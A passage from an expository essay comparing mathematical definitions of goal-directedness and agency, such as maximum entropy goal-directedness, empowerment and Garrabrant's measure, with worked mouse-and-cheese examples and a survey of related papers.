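The screening condition matters. A mouse that always finds cheese placed on a random side of its cage has an MEG of 0.69 towards the cheese but zero towards its own position, because it ends up left and right equally often. Its position doesn't screen off the cheese, since whether it gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese was.

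When the condition holds, we don't need to follow a system far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed towards a goal next week must also be directed towards some goal tomorrow. But the nearer goal may be narrower than the true one. In their grid experiment with a three-square goal area, MEG was 16.8 towards the true goal and 33.6 towards a learned utility function over squares. The second value was higher because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares.

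### A chain from power to empowerment

All these theorems relate MEG to itself. The strongest proof that connects different quantities comes from Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a person who pursues one of N possible goals, which an observer doesn't know, and they compare four quantities:

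- **Individual power** is log₂ Σ C^ζ, where C is the probability of attaining each goal if the person pursued it, and ζ is at least 1.
- **Goal revelation** is how many bits the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens.
- **Directed information** is how many bits the person's actions carry, step by step, into what happens.
- **Empowerment** is the most directed information that any behaviour could produce.

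The formula for power resembles Rényi's, and a larger ζ likewise gives more weight to the largest probabilities. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham derived the power formula from a list of conditions, including additivity over independent games.

The theorem gives goal revelation a lower bound that rises with individual power and two upper bounds, the directed information and empowerment. The lower bound holds because someone who usually attains their goal makes it easy to guess. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information because a goal can affect the world only through actions, and it can't exceed empowerment because empowerment is the maximum of the directed information.

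In our mouse example, a light now signals which side to go to, with both sides equally likely, and the mouse obeys with probability 0.8. The floor is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and an observer who sees where the mouse went also learns 0.28 bits about the light. The actions carry 1 bit about where the mouse ends up, because the two steps lead to different places, and empowerment is also 1 bit. If the mouse always tries to obey but walks on ice that reverses a quarter of all steps, all four quantities equal 0.19 bits.

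In the first case, 0.28 bits is 0.193 nats, exactly our mouse's MEG, because both calculations subtract the uncertainty left in the mouse's choice from ln 2. The two values differ on ice, where the obedient mouse has a MEG of 0.69 nats but reveals only 0.13 nats. A high revelation doesn't imply any attainment, since a mouse that always does the opposite of what the light signals reveals a full bit about its instructions and never carries them out. Empowerment can also be high when revelation is zero, as when a mouse can ring any of 256 bells but none of them is relevant to its goal.

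In simulated random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives a bound in the other direction. When ζ > 1, its metric of power is at least as large as a version of empowerment with an added entropy term.

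### Comparisons without a proof

In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which identifies systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. They list differences but prove no theorem relating the two. One difference is that the causal test requires finding a variable in the model that serves as the agent's utility, such as getting the cheese, while MEG attaches a hypothetical utility to that variable and measures whether this helps prediction. Under both approaches, a system isn't directed towards something it can't affect.

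*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) brings the approaches closer together. It defines a system as an agent for a utility function if the system's policy is a best response however we change the rest of the world. Every system meets this definition if the utility function is constant, because every policy is then optimal. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two versions of the world. But a system that changes its policy for any reason still passes with a constant utility function, whereas MEG gives that function a score of zero.

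Our 0.8 mouse fails the paper's test for cheese because its steps are never exactly optimal. The definition allows other standards of rationality, so one could replace best responses with MEG's model policies, but the paper leaves most alternatives to later work.

Xu and Rivera's appendix "Mathematical equivalences" contains no theorems, but it uses substitution to relate their ratio to Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent. The odds that a system is an agent equal the ratio if the agents on Orseau's list are the optimal policies for random rewards, the devices are all possible policies, agents make no errors, and we see the system in every situation.

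For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, both methods then give odds of 2, or a probability of 2/3. The earlier figure of 0.85 came from different lists, whose error rates are unknown.

We can also connect Orseau's method to MEG if the only device on the list is a random mouse. Our mouse's 16 successes in 20 trials had a probability of 1 in 101,745 under the agent explanation, against 1 in 1,048,576 for a random mouse. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2.33 nats, or 0.117 per trial. With the same success rate, it would be 0.191 per trial after 2,000 trials, and it approaches the MEG of 0.193 in the long run, so MEG is the long-run rate at which evidence builds up that the mouse isn't random.

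Xu and Rivera also discuss a definition by Vanessa Kosoy. For each candidate goal, we find the simplest policy that achieves it at least as well as the actual policy, then subtract the length of the goal's description from the length of that simplest policy's description. The score is the largest difference over all goals. This definition has the same form as Garrabrant's measure, with description length in place of disturbance, but we can't compute it in general.

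One of their experiments counts against a link between coherence and their classifier's measure of goal-directedness. John Wentworth, an AI researcher, calls a policy coherent if some way of assigning values to situations makes all its choices consistent. They made policies for a simulated taxi incoherent by switching 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifier rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

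### Goals from entropy

Some theories explain purposeful behaviour without giving the agent a reward. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that three of them are variations on one principle, maximising entropy under constraints.

Empowerment is the simplest case. The information that actions carry about observations is the entropy of the observations minus the entropy that remains once we know the action. Maximising this information therefore means having many possible results while keeping control over which one occurs.

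In active inference, an agent's model of the world includes the observations it prefers. The agent chooses actions with low expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence of the expected observations from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state. Kiefer cites an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case in which all policies are equally risky.

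His own derivation of this connection mistakenly uses the entropy of the policies where the formula for information needs the entropy of the observations. If both of a mouse's steps led to the same spot, his expression would give 1 bit, although the mouse would control nothing. The general idea still holds, but this part of the argument doesn't prove it.

The third theory is the maximum occupancy principle, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022). Its agents maximise the entropy of their future paths of actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that this entropy is the only measure of path occupancy consistent with additivity and some other intuitive properties. The result is similar to Shannon's uniqueness theorem, but it identifies what an agent should maximise, not how goal-directed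 the agent is.

Suppose a mouse must choose between two doors. One leads to a dead end, and the other to a room with two more doors. If the mouse maximizes the entropy of its path, it takes each of the three possible paths with equal probability, so it avoids the dead end two-thirds of the time. Its first choice has a MEG of 0.057 nats towards avoiding the dead end, although nobody gave it that goal.

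Kiefer objects that this depends on modelling death as a state with no entropy, when a real body decays into disorder. If the dead end led to ten equally likely states, and we counted the entropy of states as well as actions, ten of the twelve possible paths would go through the dead end, and the mouse would enter it five times in six. He concludes that the theory contains a hidden constraint, that the agent must survive and remain able to act.

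Although the theories share a principle, they can predict different behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid with intermittent food sources in two opposite corners. The maximum-occupancy agents moved between both sources, while the active-inference and empowerment agents mostly stayed near one. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, combine two of the theories in a worked example rather than a theorem, using empowerment to grade active-inference agents in a simulated maze as having zero, intermediate or high agency.

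### MEG and Garrabrant's measure

Garrabrant's measure is the smallest change to a default that would make it do at least as well as the policy. MEG has nearly the same form. We can derive this for one decision with n actions, a policy p and a model policy m.

1. The model policy is m = e^(βU)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so ln m = βU − ln Z. The average of ln m under p therefore depends on p only through its expected utility.
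2. At the best β, m has the same expected utility as p. The average of ln m under p is then the same as under m itself, which is minus the entropy of m. Hence MEG = ln n − H(m).
3. For any policy p′, ln n − H(p′) is the KL divergence D(p′‖uniform). Of all policies with p's expected utility, m has the highest entropy, so it has the lowest divergence.

Therefore

MEG = the smallest D(p′‖uniform), over all policies p′ with the same expected utility as p.

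If the situation varies, as with cheese on the left or right, we average over the situations. Garrabrant's measure, with random behaviour as the default, is the smallest D(uniform‖p′) over all p′ with at least the same expected utility as the policy. If the policy beats chance, the smallest value occurs at equal expected utility, because doing better takes a larger departure from the default. For such policies, the two measures differ only in the direction of the divergence.

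| Chance of reaching the cheese | MEG (nats) | Garrabrant (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 1 | 0.693 | infinite |

The two directions differ in which mouse we watch. If we watch our 0.8 mouse, each step gives on average 0.193 nats of evidence that it isn't a random mouse. If we watch a random mouse, each step gives on average 0.223 nats of evidence that it isn't ours. The last entry is infinite because a random mouse will sooner or later miss the cheese, and one miss proves that it isn't the perfect mouse.

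For a given decision and goal, both measures depend only on expected utility and rise with it above chance. The same is true of the share of capability that Everitt and colleagues measure, as long as the mouse's capability is fixed, so we can convert between the three in this setting. For example, a share of 0.6 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8 and a MEG of 0.193.

The link is weaker when actions have uncertain results, because Garrabrant's measure is based on outcomes and MEG is based on actions. The obedient mouse on ice has the highest possible MEG, 0.69 nats, but 0.14 nats on Garrabrant's measure, because it raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.75.

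### A family with an order

Since MEG is a minimum KL divergence, we can replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α. For a policy p′ and a uniform default over n actions, the Rényi divergence is ln n − H_α(p′), where H_α is the Rényi entropy in nats. Setting α = 1 gives MEG. The table compares our mouse with one that has to find the only tunnel with cheese among 16. The second mouse picks the right tunnel a quarter of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other 15.

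| Order | Two sides, success rate 0.8 | 16 tunnels, success rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.470 |
| Infinity | 0.470 | 1.386 |

Our mouse is slightly more goal-directed at order 1, but the tunnel mouse is more goal-directed at the higher orders. The measure of order infinity depends only on how many times likelier than chance the favourite action is, which is 1.6 for our mouse and 4 for the tunnel mouse.

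Garrabrant's measure also belongs to this family. If we divide each score by its order and let the order fall towards zero, the result for our mouse approaches 0.223. So one parameter connects the two measures, much as the order connects Shannon entropy to min-entropy.

This shows that we can build a family, but not that the family is useful. For one decision and one goal, every order ranks the policies that beat chance in the same way, by expected utility, so the orders can disagree only when we compare different tasks or goals. The basic properties proved for MEG don't favour order 1, because every positive order gives a score that doesn't depend on the scale of utilities, lies between 0 and ln n, and is zero for a goal the agent can't affect. Order 1 has a clear meaning as a rate of evidence, but we know of no question about goal-directedness that we could answer with order 2.

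### Which pairs have a link?

| Pair | Status | What the link is or requires |
|---|---|---|
| MEG towards a target and towards variables that screen it off | Proved | The second is at least as high |
| Individual power and goal revelation | Proved | Power sets a floor under revelation |
| Goal revelation and empowerment | Proved | Revelation can't exceed empowerment |
| MEG and Garrabrant's measure | Special case | One decision, random default, actions with certain results |
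| MEG and the share of capability | Special case | Same decision, goal and capability |
| MEG and goal revelation | Special case | Two equally likely instructions, equal error rates, actions with certain results |
| MEG and Orseau and colleagues' probability | Special case | Random behaviour is the only device, and we watch for a long time |
| Orseau and colleagues' probability and Xu and Rivera's ratio | Special case | Matching lists of agents and devices, no errors |
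| MEG and Kenton and colleagues' causal test | None found | They agree where the system has no influence |
| MEG and Xu and Rivera's ratio | None found | |
| Biehl and Virgo's definition and any of the others | None found | |

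## Where does the comparison with entropy fail?

The definitions of goal-directedness are linked in a few ways, but not enough to make them a family. The entropies mostly meet five criteria for a family: a common input, conditions that single out each definition, conversions or limits between definitions, a task for each definition, and an explanation of why the definitions disagree. The definitions of goal-directedness do worse on all five.

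| Test | Entropies | Definitions of goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Common input | Strong, except for Clausius's | Weak |
| Singling-out conditions | Fair to strong | Weak |
| Conversions or limits | Fair to strong | Weak, mostly special cases |
| A task of its own | Strong, except for most Tsallis orders | Fair, but without a coding theorem |
| Disagreements explained | Fair to strong | Fair, case by case |

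### Different inputs and a choice of goal

MEG starts from a policy, Kenton and colleagues' causal test from a set of experiments, Biehl and Virgo's definition from a machine's internal states, and Garrabrant's measure from distributions over outcomes. These different starting points don't necessarily make the comparison with entropy fail. A complete causal model of a mouse, including its brain and every change we might make to its cage, would supply most of these inputs, much as a model of a gas's molecules lets us apply Shannon's formula to the gas.

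Choosing the goal is a bigger problem, because most of the definitions require someone to supply it. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid with a cliff, a policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 towards the grid's own reward but 26.1 towards a utility function they had fitted to its behaviour. At the extreme, if a system's own actions can count as its goal, a mouse that only walks in circles is perfectly directed towards walking in circles. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variable.

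MEG also depends on how finely we describe the actions. Our mouse, which steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8, scores 0.19 nats. Suppose we distinguish two kinds of step away from the cheese, a short one and a long one. The mouse hasn't changed, but choosing at random now means stepping towards the cheese only a third of the time, so its score rises to 0.46.

Shannon's entropy also changes when we distinguish more outcomes, but the chain rule determines the size of the change. If our four-letter source printed half of its Ds in red, its entropy would rise by 1/8 of a bit. MEG has no comparable rule for splitting actions.

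Two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores. Two mice might follow the same rule everywhere except at the entrance to a maze. One turns into a room where the rule leads straight to cheese, and the other into a room where it makes the mouse wander at random. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG, because a score reflects only the situations a system actually meets.

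### Conditions without a centre

The six conditions in *Optimisation Measures* lead to a single formula, but that formula is rescaled expected utility, which the post presents as a disappointing result. The basic properties proved for MEG also hold for the versions of other orders, so they don't single out MEG. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds agents as they define them, but they don't prove that no other definition is reasonable.

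The entropies also had an agreed starting point in Shannon's entropy, which already had its coding theorems when Rényi and Tsallis generalised it. Both checked that their formulas reduced to Shannon's at order 1. Goal-directedness has no agreed starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to come. In the meantime, it suggests measuring an AI system's time horizon, the difficulty of the tasks it completes about half the time. Time horizon measures ability, which Everitt and colleagues tried to separate from goal-directedness.

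MEG has the most theorems and might become the central definition, but Xu and Rivera's ratio and the causal test don't reduce to it in any known limit.

### What does a score buy?

Shannon's coding theorem gives a limit that no code can beat and that codes can approach by using long blocks. The nearest equivalent for MEG is the number of trials needed to tell a mouse from one that chooses at random. Starting from even odds, about 36 trials typically give odds of a thousand to one that our 0.8 mouse isn't choosing at random.

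If we see only whether the mouse gets the cheese, no test can do better in the long run. Gour and Tomamichel (2020) note in *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles* that relative entropies such as the KL divergence determine the critical rate in this kind of test. In our example, the KL divergence equals MEG.

MEG isn't a general limit on how well someone who sees every step can detect patterns in behaviour. A mouse that always steps left has a MEG of zero towards the cheese, yet after ten steps the odds are already 1,024 to one that it isn't random. We also can't predict from a score of 0.19 what the mouse would do in another cage, which is often what people want to know when they ask about its goals.

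The other definitions are useful too. The causal test indicates whether a system would adapt, and the share of capability measures how much of its ability the system uses. But no theorem shows that a given score equals the best result anyone could achieve at a separately described task.

Most of the disagreements in the mouse examples have explanations. But each explanation covers only one pair of definitions, whereas the order of a Rényi entropy accounts for a range of disagreements.

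### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with cases meant to cause trouble for MEG and similar measures:

- A mouse wanders through a cage that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so they say we can't distinguish random wandering from pursuing cheese.
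- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is random and optimal at once.
- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it steps.

MEG is zero in all three cases, because no choice of action changes the expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a theorem about MEG may cover the stone, but they object that if zero is the highest possible score, all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equally goal-directed, but they all score zero, which is the bottom of the scale. For the black hole, they think the answer depends on what we mean by affecting the outcome, but this doesn't change the score as long as both steps lead to the same utility.

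The empty cage is a stronger objection if the mouse searches every corner methodically, because it then seems to be after cheese, and MEG towards getting cheese can't detect that. Biehl and Virgo's definition can, because it doesn't require the mouse's beliefs to be true. This seems a better reason to keep both definitions than to give up on measurement.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. We can add conditions to the description of a goal indefinitely, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to tell the resulting goals apart.

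For example, a mouse might choose among four tunnels, one with cheddar and another with brie, rearranged at random for each trial. If it always takes the cheddar, its MEG is 0.69 nats towards cheese of any kind and 1.39 towards cheddar. If every trial takes place in the morning, its MEG towards "cheddar in the morning" is also 1.39, and only evening trials could distinguish the two goals.

Entropy also depends on granularity, since no formula determines whether red and black Ds count as different letters. Granularity is therefore a weak objection to a family of definitions of goal-directedness. But the family lacks an exact rule for relating fine and coarse descriptions. The screening theorem from the previous section guarantees only that MEG towards the kind of cheese is at least as high as MEG towards cheese in general, whereas the chain rule for entropy gives the exact difference.

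A measure of fit can also be objective. When we encode one source of letters with a code designed for another, we choose the code, but the number of extra digits needed is a fact about the code and the source. In the same way, MEG can be a fact about a mouse and a utility function together.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the weights determine what a network does, so if the two groups behave differently, the weights must contain the information, and the experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract it. Xu and Rivera's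 classifier used a model's internal activity, which may be easier to read than raw weights.

Their philosophical conclusion is compatible with keeping several definitions. They hold that several interpretations of a system's intentions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. These interpretations may ascribe different goals to the system, whereas a family of measures would score the same goal in several ways. Their argument counts against a single, context-free number for a system's goal-directedness, but it doesn't establish a family because it doesn't relate the interpretations to one another. They also accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings.

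### Could we agree on an ordering first?

The best reply to these failures is that thermodynamic and Shannon entropy also had different inputs until an ordering connected them. Lieb and Yngvason's construction starts by ordering states according to which can turn into which others, and the same construction leads to majorization when applied to probability distributions. We could similarly agree on when one system is at least as goal-directed as another, and then study every function that respects this ordering.

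Gour and Tomamichel derive a lot from such an approach. Apart from a choice of unit, they require only that an entropy respect majorization and be additive for independent systems. They don't assume the chain rule, because they see no clear reason why every additive measure of uncertainty should obey it. Shannon assumed continuity, but here it follows from the other conditions when every outcome has nonzero probability.

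Under these two conditions, the entropy of our 65-outcome lottery must lie between its min-entropy, 1 bit, and its entropy of order 0, 6.02 bits. The framework generally excludes the Tsallis entropy because it isn't additive. Averages of several Rényi entropies meet both conditions, so the conditions allow more entropies than Rényi's original family.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) provides a precedent for ordering agents as well. It compares the intelligence of two agents by letting each environment vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. With finitely many environments, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any voting rule meeting two reasonable conditions makes one environment a dictator, whose preference always prevails. Alexander proves that for any agent and any one environment, some other agent earns the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions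 and ignoring everything it observes, so a single environment would be a poor test of intelligence.

With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist. They use an ultrafilter, which specifies the collections of environments that count as a winning majority. These rules can compare any two agents, and their rankings never go in circles. But the rankings depend on which environments and which ultrafilter we choose, and no one can explicitly construct an ultrafilter without a dictator. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still preferred this comparison to a well-known numerical measure of intelligence, because the comparison made it possible to prove results.

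Alexander's ordering concerns intelligence, and there seems to be no published equivalent for goal-directedness. As an illustration, we can say that one mouse is at least as directed towards cheese as another if it gets the cheese at least as often in every version of the cage:

| Mouse | Success on the normal floor | Success on the moving floor |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard-wired, with errors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
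| Hard-wired, without errors | 1 | 0 |

The adaptable mouse ranks above the hard-wired mouse that makes errors. The adaptable mouse and the perfect hard-wired mouse are not comparable, just as majorization leaves some pairs of distributions unranked. Functions that respect the ordering can rank these two mice differently. If both floors are equally common, the adaptable mouse has the higher average success rate, 0.8 to 0.5. If nine trials in ten use the normal floor, the perfect hard-wired mouse has the higher average, 0.9 to 0.8. The adaptable mouse has the higher worst-case success rate whatever the mix of floors. The weight we give to rare floors would then play a role like the order of a Rényi entropy.

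This ordering also connects some existing definitions. A mouse that ignores the floor succeeds with some probability p on the normal floor and 1 − p on the moving one, so it can't beat chance on both. A mouse that beats chance on both must therefore respond to the floor, as the causal test requires.

MEG also preserves the ordering for mice that beat chance, even in tasks with several steps. MacDermott and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their formula. The log-probability of an action under the model policy is β times the action's value minus β times the value of the current situation. The action's value includes the average value of the next situation, so when we add up the steps, the values of all later situations cancel. This leaves β times the policy's expected utility, minus a term that is the same for every policy. At the best β, the score therefore rises with expected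 utility when expected utility is above chance.

### Why is the ordering hard to state?

This ordering works only for one goal at a time. To say that a mouse is more goal-directed than a thermostat, we would have to compare success at getting cheese with success at keeping a room warm. If we instead judge each system by the goal that fits it best, the mouse that walks in circles ranks as high as any other system.

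How the mice compare also depends on which cages we allow. If we allow every imaginable cage, we can always build one that rewards a mouse's mistakes, so almost no mouse does at least as well as another in every cage. If we allow only one cage, a mouse that replays the right steps does as well as one that looks for cheese. We need a list between these extremes, and the mice don't determine which one.

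Majorization avoids this difficulty because it rests on shuffling the outcomes at random and forgetting how we shuffled them, which clearly can't reduce uncertainty. For goal-directedness, an obvious candidate is to replace some of a system's actions with random ones. A mouse that seeks cheese then reaches it less often, but a mouse that avoids cheese reaches it more often. Even MEG doesn't always fall when we add randomness. In the cliff experiment, it fell to 0.001 as the share of random moves rose to 0.8, then increased to 0.008 at 0.9. This tiny increase may be a numerical error, but MEG does rise above zero again when a policy drops below chance.

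We would also have to agree on what the system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer must choose a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and that we may find an agent using one plausible set of causal variables but not another. An ordering of mice by goal-directedness could therefore change if we counted the evolution that produced them as part of the system.

Finally, the ordering by success does not account for ability. A mouse that always follows a poor sense of smell gets less cheese than one with a good nose, but may be trying just as hard. Comparing each mouse with its own best possible result would fix this, but would require knowing what each mouse could achieve in every cage.

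### Sorting agency into levels and dimensions

Several recent proposals sort agency into types or levels without first seeking a formula. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) distinguish four levels: goal-directedness, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. They argue that most theories based on the intentional stance work upwards from the first level, while philosophers discussing free will usually assume the fourth.

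Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use three classes instead. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules through their activity. They regard Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency. Of our two mice, only the adaptable one would be in Class III. The boundaries are less clear for simpler machines. They list classical on/off thermostats under Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II.

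Other schemes describe agency along several dimensions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sorts agency into eight types by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A corporation, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent. The typology can help a court decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't measure how strongly anything pursues a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, makes goal-directed behaviour one dimension and divides it into intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) separates an agent's goals, memory and way of generating policies, but it leaves open what counts as achieving a goal and presents its scheme as a conceptual decomposition rather than a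 formal model.

These proposals can be useful before anyone has the data that MEG requires, because a company can describe a system's memory and the goals it accepts without calculating a maximum-entropy policy. But their separate dimensions don't work like the orders of a Rényi entropy. We calculate the entropy of every order from the same distribution, and together these entropies determine its probabilities. We have no similar way to calculate a system's resilience from its goal complexity, or to work out how much of one compensates for a lack of the other.

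We could order graded profiles by ranking one system above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension. Any increasing function of the scores would respect that ordering, so without something like additivity, far too many measures would qualify.

Even the levels within one dimension can depend on how we measure them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its description, the computing resources needed to achieve it, or the number and interaction of its components. Winning at chess has a short description but takes a lot of computing to achieve against a strong opponent, so it could be simple by the first measure and complex by the second. We would need a theorem relating the two measures to know when their levels must agree.
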